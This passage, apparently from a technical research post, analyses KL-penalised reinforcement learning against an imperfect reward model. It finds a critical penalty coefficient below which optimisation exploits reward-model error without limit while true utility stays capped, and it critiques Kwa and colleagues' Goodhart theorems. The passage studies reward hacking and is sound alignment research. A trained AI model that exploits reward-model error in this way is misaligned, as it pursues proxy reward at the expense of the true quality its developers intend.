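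The integral of x^(−a) out to infinity, and therefore Z(λ), is finite only if a > 1. The tilted policy's average reward involves the integral of x·x^(−a), which is finite only if a > 2. Above β_c, an exponential factor with rate λ − θ remains after tilting, so both integrals are finite for any a. The earlier condition for an optimum, a finite Z(1/β), is therefore exact except at β_c, where the tilted policy must also have a finite average reward.

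Adding independent Gaussian utility, which leaves β_c unchanged, does not change a either.

### When a is at most 1

Z is infinite at β_c, so the objective has no upper limit there. For the exponential with λ = 1, the policy that discards rewards above t and tilts the rest has Z_t = t at β = 1. Its objective is ln t, which is 4.6 at t = 100 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000.

At a = 1 the growth is much slower. If the density is proportional to exp(−x)/x for x ≥ 1, then Z_t is about 4.56·ln t. The objective reaches 4.1 at t = 1,000,000 and only 7.0 at t = 10¹⁰⁰. The objective is still unbounded, but nobody could tell this by trying increasingly large values of t.

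### When a is above 1 and at most 2

The inverse Gaussian distribution, which describes how long a randomly jittering particle with a steady drift takes to travel a fixed distance, has a = 3/2. With a mean of 1 and λ = 1, its density is

π^(−1/2)·x^(−3/2)·exp(2 − x − 1/x),

and its partition function is

Z(θ) = exp(2 − 2√(1 − θ)) for θ ≤ 1.

At θ = 1, Z = e², so no policy can have an objective above ln e² = 2 at β = 1. The average reward under tilting is the slope of ln Z, 1/√(1 − θ), which is infinite at θ = 1. The log-partition functions given in *Bregman geometry in regular exponential families* (Fall, Barat and Dobigeon, 2026) have the same contrast. Those of the exponential and gamma distributions become infinite at the edge of their parameter range, while that of the inverse Gaussian stays finite.

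At β = 1, the tilted policy is a valid probability distribution, and half of its outputs have rewards below 4.4, but its average reward is infinite. Its KL divergence from the base policy is also infinite, because it is the average of the log-ratio U − ln Z. *Closures of exponential families* (Csiszár and Matúš, 2005) proves more generally that the KL divergence between two members of an exponential family is finite only if the first has a finite average in the direction of the difference between their parameters. The tilted policy's objective is therefore infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

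For every policy with finite average reward and finite KL divergence, the objective equals 2 minus the policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy. That divergence is positive, so the objective is always below 2. Restricting the tilted policy to rewards of at most 10,000 gives an average reward of about 112 and an objective of 1.989. As this cutoff rises, the objective approaches 2 and the average reward grows without bound.

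Dymetman states that whenever Z(1/β) is finite, the optimum is a maximum attained only by the tilted policy. Here the tilted policy at β = 1 is not among the finite-reward policies he compares, so his maximum is a supremum that no policy attains. Csiszár studied this kind of situation in 1984. *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021) recounts that the solution to a KL minimisation problem in Csiszár's generalised sense can exist and have the exponential form without belonging to the set of distributions that the problem allows.

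### When a is above 2

Take a base density proportional to x^(−3)·exp(−x) for x ≥ 1. The integral of this function is 0.1097, and the average reward is 1.354. At β = 1, tilting cancels the exponential and leaves a density proportional to x^(−3), which becomes 2x^(−3) after normalisation. The remaining quantities follow directly:

Z(1) = (1/2)/0.1097 = 4.558, so ln Z = 1.517.

average reward = ∫ x·2x^(−3) dx = 2, over x from 1 to infinity.

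KL = 2 − 1.517 = 0.483 nats.

The objective is 2 − 0.483 = 1.517, and no other policy reaches that value. But for any β below 1, Z is infinite and the objective has no upper limit.

The table compares this reward with the inverse Gaussian. Both have λ = 1 and β_c = 1.

| β | Inverse Gaussian: average reward | Best objective | x^(−3)·exp(−x): average reward | Best objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
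| Base policy | 1 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.41, at 0.12 nats | 1.17 | 1.47, at 0.03 nats | 1.41 |
| 1.1 | 3.32, at 1.62 nats | 1.54 | 1.75, at 0.24 nats | 1.48 |
| 1.01 | 10.0, at 8.15 nats | 1.82 | 1.94, at 0.42 nats | 1.51 |
| 1 | infinite | 2, not attained | 2, at 0.48 nats | 1.52 |
| Below 1 | no optimum | no upper limit | no optimum | no upper limit |

At β = 1.01, the optimal policy for a purely exponential reward has an average reward of 101. For the inverse Gaussian the average is 10, because it grows only like 1/√(β − β_c), and for x^(−3)·exp(−x) it is 1.94. A developer who lowered β towards 1 with this last reward would see the average reward and the KL divergence rise gently, with no sign in either that the next small step removes the optimum.

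With larger values of a, the average reward and KL divergence change even less as β approaches its critical value. For a density proportional to x^(−5)·exp(−x) for x ≥ 1, the average reward rises from 1.22 under the base policy to 1.33 at β = 1, where the KL divergence is 0.07 nats.

The largest rewards change in a way that averages don't show. At β_c, the tilted policy's rewards have density 2x^(−3), so the chance of a reward above x is 1/x². This is a heavy tail, which the base policy's rewards don't have. Among 10,000 outputs, the largest reward is typically about 6 under the base policy, 24 at β = 1.1 and 100 at the critical value β = 1.

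The heavy tail also means that a policy with a much higher average reward can score almost as well as the optimum at β_c. For example, we can take the tilted policy and, with probability 0.000049, replace its output with a draw from the same policy conditioned on the reward being above a million. These outputs have an average reward of two million, so the overall average rises from 2 to 100. The tilted policy gives them a total probability of 10⁻¹², so the change adds at most 0.000049 × ln(10¹²), or 0.0014 nats, of KL divergence from the tilted policy. The objective is therefore within 0.0014 of its maximum. This is the theorem of Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed error, with the tilted policy in place of the base policy.

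At β = 1 the optimal policy has an average reward of 2, but for any larger average there are policies whose objective is almost as high. A training run that stopped very near the maximum objective could end up with either kind of policy. Just above the threshold, policies with a very large average reward no longer come close to the maximum. An average reward of 100 requires a KL divergence from the base policy of at least 100 − 1.517 = 98.48 nats, so at β = 1.01 the objective of such a policy is at most 0.53, while the maximum is 1.51.

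### How the power can arise

Variation in tail rates within a single prompt can produce any of these tails. Suppose a prompt has many kinds of answer, each with exponentially distributed error at its own rate r between 1 and 2. If a fixed share of answers has a rate of exactly 1, those answers dominate the tail and a is 0. If the rates are instead spread evenly from 1 to 2, the average of exp(−rx) falls like exp(−x)/x, and a is 1.

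If answers become scarcer as r approaches 1, a is larger. When the density of rates is 2(r − 1), which falls to zero at r = 1, a is 2. When the density is 3(r − 1)², a is 3, and an ordinary optimum exists at β = 1, with an average reward of 1.8 compared with 0.58 for the base policy.

Problems with the same β_c of 1 can therefore behave very differently, depending on how many answers have nearly the worst error rate. The earlier example with one exponential reward in a million is an extreme case of a = 0.

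### Regular, steep and non-steep families

Statisticians have names for these cases. The tilted policies for all values of θ form an exponential family, a set of distributions obtained by exponentially reweighting one base distribution. The family is regular if the set of θ with finite Z is open, meaning it excludes its endpoints. It is steep if the slope of ln Z becomes infinite at every endpoint.

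When a is at most 1, the set of allowed θ excludes λ, and the family is regular. When a is above 1 and at most 2, the set includes λ but the slope is infinite there, so the family is steep but not regular. When a is above 2, the slope at λ is finite and the family is not steep. These labels assume that the left tail, which matters when θ is negative, causes no failure of regularity or steepness at the other end of the range. *Non-Steepness and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Properties of the Truncated Multivariate Normal Distributions* (Levine, Richards and Su, 2023) also defines steepness at a single endpoint, and only the endpoint λ matters for a KL penalty.

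Every regular exponential family is steep, by a theorem of Barndorff-Nielsen that *Convergence of projected stochastic natural gradient variational inference* (2026) restates. With one parameter, this is because if ln Z rises to infinity as θ approaches a finite λ, its slope must be unbounded.

Barndorff-Nielsen introduced steepness in his 1978 book on exponential families. Brown's *Fundamentals of Statistical Exponential Families* (1986) covers both steep families and the practice of labelling each member of a family by its average. A theorem of Barndorff-Nielsen, quoted in Sei and Matsuzoe's *Open problems in information geometry* (2025), connects the two. For a reward with a continuous density, it implies that the family of tilted policies is steep exactly when every value between the lowest and highest possible rewards is the average reward of some policy in the family.

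Under the x^(−3)·exp(−x) distribution, rewards have no upper limit, but no tilted policy has an average reward above 2. No choice of β therefore gives an average of 3, although other policies do. With the exponential or inverse Gaussian distribution, choosing β can produce any average reward above the base policy's.

Sei and Matsuzoe also construct a two-dimensional example whose base density falls like the inverse fourth power of x. It allows no positive tilt, and the averages that tilting can reach are bounded. In one dimension, a heavy-tailed reward of this kind corresponds to λ = 0, so the base policy itself is at the endpoint and β_c is infinite.

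Levine and colleagues remark that most exponential families used in practice are regular and that statisticians know fewer examples of non-steep ones. They give the normal distribution cut off on one side as a non-steep example. This is weak evidence about which case a reward model would fall into, because statisticians choose families partly for convenience, while nobody chooses the tail of a reward model's errors.

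### In what sense this is a phase transition

In statistical physics, a system's free energy is proportional to −ln Z, and a phase transition occurs where the free energy stops being a smooth function of temperature or another control parameter. Dymetman identifies −ln Z with free energy and β with a temperature. As calculated above, ln Z is smooth at every β above β_c and stops being smooth at β_c for every value of a, so there is a phase transition at β_c in this sense.

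What a developer would see depends on a.

| | a ≤ 1 | 1 < a ≤ 2 | a > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical name | regular | steep, not regular | not steep |
| Best objective as β falls to β_c | diverges | approaches a finite limit | approaches a finite limit |
| Average reward and KL divergence as β falls to β_c | diverge | diverge | approach finite limits |
| Optimal policy at β_c | none | none | exists |
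| Best objective just below β_c | infinite | jumps to infinity | jumps to infinity |

At β_c, the variance of the reward involves the integral of x^(2−a), so it diverges for a up to 3 and is finite for larger a. For the density x^(−3)·exp(−x), the divergence is only logarithmic, and the standard deviation rises from 1.2 at β = 1.1 to 2.1 at β = 1.01. This rise is only a faint warning that β is close to β_c, and there is no such warning when a = 5.

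The comparison with phase transitions in physics is limited. Water has a stable state on each side of its freezing point, but the training problem has no optimal policy below β_c. Phase transitions in matter also come from very many particles acting together, whereas this one comes from a single infinite tail. With finitely many possible outputs, ln Z is smooth at every β, so any transition is a steep but continuous change.

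## What happens when the penalty is weaker than the critical value?

Below β_c the training objective has no upper limit, so training has no optimum to converge to. In an idealised model of training, the average reward becomes infinite after a finite time. Real training can reinforce only the outputs it has sampled, so the average reward rises more slowly.

### A policy that rarely departs from the base policy

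For a given threshold t and probability p, a policy can assign total probability p to outputs with error above t and 1 − p to the rest, while keeping the relative probabilities within each group the same as in the base policy. If the base policy's error is exponentially distributed with rate λ, it exceeds t with probability exp(−λt).

Errors above t average t + 1/λ, so for large t the new policy's average reward exceeds the base policy's by about pt. Each output above t becomes p·exp(λt) times as probable, which adds p(λt + ln p) to the KL divergence. The other outputs add about (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). Altogether

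KL ≈ pλt − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H(p) is never more than ln 2, or 0.69. The gain in the objective over the base policy is then

pt − β(pλt − H(p)) = pt(1 − βλ) + βH(p).

If β is below 1/λ, the factor 1 − βλ is positive, and for any fixed p the gain grows without limit as t increases. With λ = 1, β = 0.5, p = 0.01 and t = 1,000, the average reward is 11, the KL divergence is 9.94 nats and the objective is 6.03, compared with 1 for the base policy. Increasing t to a million raises the objective to about 5,001, although 99% of outputs are still typical of the base policy.

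The argument also works when the error is not exactly exponential. For any reward with tail rate λ, we can choose a rate r between λ and 1/β. For large enough t, P(U > t) is above exp(−rt), so the KL divergence is at most about prt and the gain is at least about pt(1 − βr).

Training also cannot get stuck at a local maximum if the model can represent mixtures of policies. The KL divergence is convex in the policy, so the objective of a mixture of two policies is at least the weighted average of their objectives. When β is below β_c, a better policy always exists, and mixing a little of it into the current policy raises the objective.

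### The cost of reward in nats

Kwa and colleagues use the same construction to prove their theorem on heavy-tailed error. They set p = c/t, so that the average reward rises by at least about c however large t is, and show that the KL divergence is at most about

−(c/t)·ln F̄(t).

Under a heavy tail, −ln F̄(t) grows more slowly than t, so this bound shrinks to zero. Under an exponential tail, −ln F̄(t) is λt and the bound is cλ for every t. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10, using the exponential with λ = 1 and the Pareto distribution with F̄(x) = 1/x³.

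| t | p | Exponential: KL (nats) | Pareto: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.67 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.94 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10.00 | 0.0003 |

The average reward rises by 10 in every exponential case and by about 15 in every Pareto case. As the departures become rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence goes to zero for the Pareto but not for the exponential. For the exponential, the tilted policies reach a given average reward with the least KL divergence, but they do only slightly better, needing 7.6 nats for the same rise of 10. For very large rewards, their KL divergence approaches λ nats per unit of reward.

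The reward gain and KL penalty can also be compared for a single output. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scores highly, and found that the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their base model, Llama 2-chat. They calculate that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and an average reward only about 0.026 higher. At that frequency, the reward gain would exceed the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.002.

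An estimate from samples can miss a KL divergence of 10 nats. In the example with t = 1,000 and p = 0.01, a set of 50 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no error above 1,000. In that case, the average log-ratio is −0.01, while the true divergence is 9.94 nats.

### How fast the objective grows

At β = β_c the construction above gains only βH(p), which is at most 0.69β. The objective is nevertheless unbounded there for an exponential error, and the tilted policies, whose rewards are exponentially distributed, show why. With λ = 1, a policy of this kind with average reward m has a KL divergence of m − 1 − ln m, so its objective is

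m − β(m − 1 − ln m) = (1 − β)m + β(1 + ln m).

| Average reward m | β = 1.1 | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 | −3.8 | 5.6 | 15.0 | 52.8 |
| 1,000 | −91 | 7.9 | 107 | 504 |

When β is below the critical value, the linear term is positive, so the objective keeps rising. At the critical value, the linear term disappears and only the logarithm is left. Above it, the linear term is negative and the objective peaks, at m = 11 for β = 1.1.

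The logarithm comes from how widely the rewards are spread. When λ = 1 the base policy's log-density at reward x is −x, so the KL divergence equals the average reward minus the differential entropy, a measure of the spread of a continuous distribution. For any policy, the objective is therefore

(1 − β)·(average reward) + β·(differential entropy).

At β = 1 the average reward cancels out of the objective, which leaves the entropy of the policy's reward distribution. An exponential distribution with mean m has entropy 1 + ln m. A uniform distribution from 0 to t has entropy ln t, the value the truncated policies reached earlier at the threshold. The policy built from p and t divides its outputs between two groups, so it can gain at most ln 2. A policy has to use many levels of reward to gain more.

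When β is just below the critical value, the logarithmic term stays larger than the linear term until m is large. At β = 0.99, the linear term is 0.01m, and it doesn't overtake the logarithmic term until m is about 755. A training run at that coefficient would at first look much like one at β = 1.

### Training with no optimum to reach

Natural-gradient ascent is a form of training that measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, instead of how much its parameters change. Suppose that the steps are infinitely small, that training uses exact averages over all outputs, and that the model can represent any distribution. Let L(y) be the log-ratio of the current policy to the base policy at output y, and let s be training time. Natural-gradient ascent then gives

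dL/ds = U − βL − c(s),

where c(s) is the policy's average of U − βL and is the same for every output. Outputs with an above-average penalised reward become more probable. Training starts from the base policy, where L = 0, and the solution has the form L = θ(s)·U − C(s), with C(s) also the same for every output. Substituting this back gives

dθ/ds = 1 − βθ, so θ(s) = (1 − exp(−βs))/β.

At every moment the policy is a tilted policy, and its tilt strength rises from 0 towards 1/β. If 1/β is below λ, training approaches the optimal policy. If β is below 1/λ, the tilt strength reaches λ at the finite time

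s* = −ln(1 − βλ)/β.

For exponential error, the average reward is 1/(λ − θ), which becomes infinite at s*. With λ = 1 and no penalty, θ(s) = s and s* is 1. A penalty of half the critical value, β = 0.5, raises s* to 2 ln 2, or 1.39, which delays the divergence by only 39%. Even at β = 0.99, s* is 4.65. The table gives the average reward for λ = 1.

| Training time s | β = 1.1 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
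|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 23 | past s* |
| 2 | 5.2 | 7.4 | past s* | past s* |
| 5 | 10.6 | 148 | past s* | past s* |

Exactly at the threshold, the average reward is exp(s), which is finite at every time but grows without bound. Early in training, the four columns are hard to tell apart.

With a less ordinary tail, the end point can be hard to notice. For the density proportional to x^(−3)·exp(−x), the policy at s* is the valid tilted policy described earlier, and its average reward is only 2. The equation has no solution after s*.

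### Why sampled training differs

In the idealised equation, training adjusts the probability of every output, including those too rare to ever be sampled. A real run estimates its updates from outputs sampled from the current policy. If training only moved probability among outputs drawn from the base policy, the average reward could not exceed the highest reward among those outputs. With λ = 1, drawing ten times as many outputs would raise that limit by only about 2.3.

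However, large errors become more common as the policy's average reward rises. The base policy gives an error above 30 about once in 10¹³ draws, while a tilted policy with an average reward of 11 gives one in about 6.5% of draws. A language model can get from the first policy to the second only if reinforcing high-scoring outputs makes similar, still higher-scoring outputs more probable before the model has produced any of them. The idealised equation assumes that this generalisation works perfectly. A model that generalises badly could stay at a modest reward even with β far below β_c, so a modest reward would be weak evidence about whether an optimum exists.

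Kwa and colleagues note that several training algorithms also limit how far a policy may move from the one that produced the current data. This limit affects how fast the average reward rises, but not where it ends up. Changing the mean of an exponential reward distribution from m to m′ produces a KL divergence of m′/m − 1 − ln(m′/m) nats from the current policy, which depends only on the ratio of the two means. A limit of 0.01 nats per update therefore allows the average reward to rise by about 15% each time. With λ = 1 and β at or below 1, every such rise improves the objective, and about 50 updates would take the average reward from 1 to 1,000. The KL divergence from the base policy would then be 992 nats. A cap on that total divergence differs from a per-update limit because it does not reset after each update.

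### The same threshold in control theory

Control engineers met this problem decades before anyone trained language models on reward. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, generalised earlier work by Jacobson on controllers that do not simply minimise expected cost. For a random cost C, a risk-sensitive controller minimises

(1/θ)·ln E[exp(θC)].

A positive θ makes the controller averse to risk, since the exponential gives large costs extra weight. The controller's objective is β ln Z(1/β) with cost in place of reward and 1/θ in place of β. It therefore equals the value reached by an opponent who changes the noise probabilities to maximize expected cost minus 1/θ times the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023) call this opponent the "phantom other", Whittle's term.

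The notes work through a one-step example. An object is a distance x from its target, the controller moves it by u, and Gaussian noise w with variance Σ then disturbs it. The cost is ½[Ru² + S(x − u + w)²], where R and S are positive weights on effort and on the final distance. The best move is

u = Sx/(S + R − θΣSR).

With R, S and Σ all equal to 1, the controller closes half the distance when θ is close to 0 and 91% of it at θ = 0.9.

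The expected exponential cost, E[exp(θC)], is infinite once θ reaches 1/(SΣ), which is 1 in this case, whatever the controller does. This is because the square of a Gaussian variable has an exponential tail, and here the chance that the cost exceeds a large c falls like exp(−c/(SΣ)), up to slower-varying factors. The notes give a higher critical value, θ = (1/Σ)(1/S + 1/R), or 2 here, which is where the formula for u becomes infinite. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives a general condition that agrees with the lower value. It also states that the risk-sensitive objective exists for every θ when the dynamics are bounded, and otherwise only for small enough θ.

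Whittle's followers call this failure neurotic breakdown, in which a controller's pessimism about luck outweighs all its information about the odds. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) defines it as occurring when a problem's optimal value is finite at one level of risk aversion and infinite at a higher one, and notes that this can happen even when every individual cost is finite. Reward training with β below β_c is closer to the optimistic counterpart, euphoric breakdown, because β ln Z(1/β) is the value a risk-seeking decision maker would assign to the base policy's random reward.

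In economics, *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) studies a decision maker who distrusts a model and imagines a malevolent opponent distorting its probabilities. The penalty on the distortion is θ times a discounted KL divergence, so θ is the β used here. A value of θ is called admissible if some decision rule can keep the objective above minus infinity. Any larger θ is then also admissible, and the greatest lower bound of the admissible values corresponds to β_c. This bound depends on the decision maker's options, since a cautious rule may leave the opponent less to exploit. Reward training has no counterpart to the decision maker, so the reward's tail under the base policy fixes the threshold.

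### Glasses that never settle

Glasses are disordered materials that take an extremely long time, perhaps forever, to reach equilibrium. In Bouchaud's trap model, which *After equilibration* (2026) restates, a system hops between energy traps whose depths E are exponentially distributed with mean T_g. At temperature T, the system stays in a trap of depth E for an average of τ₀·exp(E/T), where τ₀ is a constant time, and then moves to a new trap at random.

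In equilibrium, the chance of finding the system at depth E would be proportional to

exp(−E/T_g)·exp(E/T).

In the trap model of glasses, the equilibrium distribution over traps has the same form as the tilted policy, with trap depth as the reward, the temperature T as β and the glass transition temperature T_g as β_c. *From entropic to energetic barriers in glassy dynamics* (2020) describes how this distribution can no longer be normalised at T_g, and how the system drifts towards ever deeper traps below T_g. Physicists call this drift ageing, because the longer the system has been evolving, the longer it typically takes to leave its current trap.

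The partition function has a direct physical meaning here: Z(1/T) is the average time spent in a newly chosen trap, divided by τ₀. The chance that a stay lasts longer than s is

P(E > T·ln(s/τ₀)) = (s/τ₀)^(−T/T_g).

Exponentially distributed depths thus give stay times that follow a power law, and the average stay is infinite when T is at or below T_g. At half of T_g, one stay in ten lasts longer than 100τ₀ and one in a thousand lasts longer than a million τ₀.

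The system drifts slowly into deeper traps. At T = T_g/2, it visits roughly a thousand traps in a time of 10⁶τ₀, and the deepest is typically about 6.9T_g. After 10¹²τ₀ it has visited about a million, and the deepest is about 13.8T_g. The greatest depth grows logarithmically with time because each new trap comes from the same distribution. Reward would climb at a similar pace if training samples kept coming from the base policy, but under the idealised natural-gradient equation it reaches infinity in finite time because the samples improve along with the policy.

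With finitely many traps, equilibrium exists at every temperature. *Aging in the trap model as a relaxation further away from equilibrium* (2012) explains that a system with a large but finite number of traps ages below the glass transition temperature T_g only until its average energy is close to that of the deepest traps, and that at equilibrium it is concentrated in those few traps. The same applies to a language model with finitely many possible outputs. If the reward errors look exponential up to some highest value and the penalty coefficient is below 1/λ, the optimal policy puts most of its probability on the few outputs with the largest errors.

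## How much true utility is gained while the proxy reward diverges?

Suppose the error is exponential with rate λ and independent of true utility V. As the KL penalty coefficient β falls to its critical value, the average error grows without bound, but average utility rises only to a finite limit. If V is normal with variance σ², that limit is σ²λ above the base policy's average. If error and utility are dependent, average utility can also fall below the base policy's.

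### Tilting a sum

An output with utility v and error x has reward v + x, so tilting multiplies its probability by exp(θv)·exp(θx). Write f_V and f_X for the densities of V and X under the base policy. If the two are independent, the tilted density is proportional to

f_V(v)·exp(θv) × f_X(x)·exp(θx).

Utility V and error X stay independent after tilting, and each has the distribution it would have without the other. The KL divergence is therefore the sum of a part from V and a part from X.

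Let V be normal with mean 0 and variance σ². Multiplying its density by exp(θv) and completing the square gives another normal density with the same variance and mean θσ². Since θ = 1/β,

E[V] = σ²/β, and the KL divergence from V is σ²/(2β²).

An optimal policy exists only when β is above 1/λ, so its average utility is below σ²λ. The table shows the gains over the base policy for σ = λ = 1.

| β | Gain in utility | Gain in error | KL from V (nats) | KL from X (nats) |
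|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.41 | 7.6 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.49 | 95.4 |
| Limit as β falls to 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.50 | infinite |

At β = 10, utility and error gain almost equally, because a weak tilt raises each one by θ times its variance, and both variances are 1. Closer to the threshold, nearly all the KL divergence from the base policy comes from the error, and utility never contributes more than half a nat. Lowering β from 1.1 to 1.01 adds 0.08 to average utility and about 88 nats to the KL divergence.

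The optimal policy at β = 1.1 has a total divergence of 8.0 nats. A policy that shifted only V could reach an average utility of √(2 × 8.0) = 4.0 with the same divergence. Training cannot find that policy from the reward alone, because the reward does not separate V from X.

For any other V with a tail lighter than exponential, the ceiling is the average of V at tilt strength λ:

ceiling = E[V·exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)],

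where both averages are over the base policy. For small λ this is close to E[V] + λ·Var(V), so the more common large errors are, the less utility there is to gain. The slower-varying factors in the error's tail do not affect it. With the error density x^(−3)·exp(−x), the optimal policy at β = 1 has an average utility of exactly 1 if V is standard normal.

### Theorem 4 and the meaning of "light-tailed"

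This ceiling seems to contradict Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, under which true utility goes to infinity as β goes to zero if X and V are light-tailed and V is unbounded above. Whether the two results conflict depends on what "light-tailed" means, which their paper does not define, although it defines "heavy-tailed" exactly.

Exponential error is light-tailed if "light-tailed" means "not heavy-tailed". But the theorem's limit cannot be taken, because no optimal policy exists when the KL penalty coefficient is below 1/λ. When the coefficient is above 1/λ, the average utility stays below the ceiling.

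If "light-tailed" means lighter than every exponential, as for a Gaussian or a bounded variable, then exponential error is excluded, an optimal policy exists at every β, and the objection disappears. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses this narrower meaning in its claim of unlimited utility for errors whose right tails are lighter than an exponential. This is probably also the meaning intended in the paper under discussion, since its proof of Theorem 2 assumes that a light-tailed distribution always has a finite mean after exponential reweighting. For an exponential tail, this holds only if the reweighting is weak enough.

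The theorem also requires X and V to be independent. Its statement omits this condition, but the paper's discussion section includes it. Without independence, the theorem is false. For example, if V is standard normal and X = −2V, both are light-tailed, but U = −V and the optimal policy's average utility is −1/β.

The proof in the appendix does not use independence, and its last step assumes its conclusion, that the average utility is infinite in the limit. A short proof works with independence and the narrower meaning. For any level c, let p be the base probability that V exceeds c + 1. After tilting, outputs with V below c have a total weight of at most exp(θc), and those with V above c + 1 have at least p·exp(θ(c + 1)). The ratio of the first weight to the second is at most exp(−θ)/p, which goes to zero as θ grows. Tilting also cannot lower the average V among the outputs below c, so as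 their share of the total weight vanishes, the overall average eventually exceeds c. With exponential error, θ can never exceed λ, so the ratio need not become small.

### Selecting outputs above a high bar

If selection keeps only outputs with reward above a bar t, an output with utility v survives when its error exceeds t − v. For exponential error and v below t, this has probability

exp(−λ(t − v)) = exp(−λt)·exp(λv).

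The factor exp(−λt) is the same for all these outputs, so selection reweights the density of V by exp(λv). This is a tilt of strength λ for every t, except that outputs with v above t always survive. As t grows, this exception stops mattering, and the average utility approaches the same ceiling as under the KL penalty.

With V standard normal and λ = 1, the ceiling of 1 is nearly reached with quite mild selection:

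| Bar t | Share of outputs kept | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 3.0% | 0.999 |

Raising the cutoff from 4 to 10 keeps fewer than one output in ten thousand and increases the average proxy reward by about 6, but almost all of that increase is error.

The constant average that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found for a goal spread uniformly from 0 to 1 is the same ceiling. Their theorem gives it as

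(λ·exp(λ) − exp(λ) + 1) / (λ(exp(λ) − 1)),

which is the general formula for the ceiling applied to a uniform V. At λ = 1 it equals 0.58, compared with 0.5 without selection, and at λ = 5 it equals 0.81. Because V cannot exceed 1, the average stops changing completely once t passes 1.

The same calculation works at a single reward level. Given U = u, the density of V is proportional to f_V(v)·exp(λv) for v ≤ u and zero above u. Cutting off the upper end can only lower the average, so the average utility at every reward level is at or below the ceiling. A policy that reweights outputs by reward alone therefore cannot raise average utility above the ceiling, whether it uses a threshold, best-of-n or tilting, and for any β.

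When β is below 1/λ, the tilt strength in the idealised natural-gradient model reaches λ just as the average reward becomes infinite, and the average utility is then exactly at the ceiling. However, a higher objective below β_c does not guarantee this much utility. The earlier policy with 1% of its probability on rewards above 1,000 has an average reward of 11 but an average utility of about 0.01, because 99% of its outputs are ordinary. The tilted policy at β = 1.1 has a similar average reward, 11.9, and an average utility of 0.91.

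A language model might exceed the ceiling if it learns features that come with real quality more easily than features that come with error, because reinforcement would then favour the quality features among outputs of equal reward. But the features that come with error could just as easily be the ones it learns more easily.

### Between no gain and unlimited gain

The two results on selection described at the start, one with no gain in utility and one with unlimited gain, are Theorems 5 and 6 of Kwa and colleagues. Both depend on how strongly selection favours an output with utility v over one with utility 0, which is the ratio

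P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

The table gives this ratio for v = 1, with the Pareto, exponential and Gaussian errors used earlier.

| Error X | t = 10 | t = 20 | Limit as t grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, tail 1/x³ | 1.37 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 15,000 | 300 million | infinite |

The proof of Theorem 5 splits the possible values of V into four ranges and shows that only the middle one, which widens slowly with t, matters in the limit. If X is subexponential, the ratio Pr(X > t − v)/Pr(X > t) approaches 1 across that range, so selection leaves the distribution of V unchanged in the limit. Exponential error is not subexponential, and its ratio is exp(λv) however large t becomes. Gaussian utility and exponential error do satisfy the theorem's other main hypothesis, that V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X.

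The proof of Theorem 6 compares outputs with V below a level c to outputs with V above c + 1. It bounds the ratio of their probabilities after selection by P(X > t − c)/P(X > t − c − 1), divided by the base probability that V exceeds c + 1. Under the theorem's hypothesis, this bound goes to zero as the threshold t rises. With exponential error, the first factor is always exp(−λ), so a fixed share of the selected outputs can stay below c. In the standard normal example with λ = 1, the selected utilities approach a normal distribution with mean 1 as t rises, so about half of them stay below 1.

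Kwa and colleagues checked the theorems with best-of-n on synthetic data. They drew n samples, up to 65,536, kept the one with the highest proxy reward, and repeated this 100 times for each n. The true utility V had a standard deviation of 2, and the error X had a standard deviation of 1 in all but one setting. With normal error, utility kept rising with n. With lognormal or Student-t error, it rose and then fell, and in five of those six cases the decline began at around 100 to 1,000 samples.

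They did not try exponential error, but we can predict the result from the ceiling. With normal V and the same standard deviations, λ is 1 and the ceiling is 2² × 1 = 4. At n = 65,536 the winning reward is typically around 13, and the winner's average utility is already 4.0. With normal error it would be about 7.7 at the same n and still rising with n.

### When utility also has an exponential tail

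So far V has had a lighter tail than X. Now let V be exponential too, with tail rate λ_V, still independent of the error. The tilted averages are

E[V] = 1/(λ_V − θ) and E[X] = 1/(λ − θ).

The optimum disappears when θ reaches the smaller of the two rates, and only the quantity with that rate diverges. The table gives the averages for λ = 1 under the base policy, at β 1% above its critical value, and in the limit.

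| λ_V | β_c | Average utility | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.8, then 3.85, then 4 | 1, then 101, then infinite |
| 1 | 1 | 1, then 101, then infinite | 1, then 101, then infinite |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25, then 126, then infinite | 1, then 4.8, then 5 |

In the last row, utility has the heavier tail, so as β falls towards β_c, utility grows without bound while the error stays bounded. A developer who saw only the reward would see almost the same divergence in the first and last rows.

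When the error has the smaller rate, the utility ceiling is 1/(λ_V − λ), which can be large if the rates are close. For example, it is 100 when λ = 1 and λ_V = 1.01. Selecting above a threshold gives the same limits.

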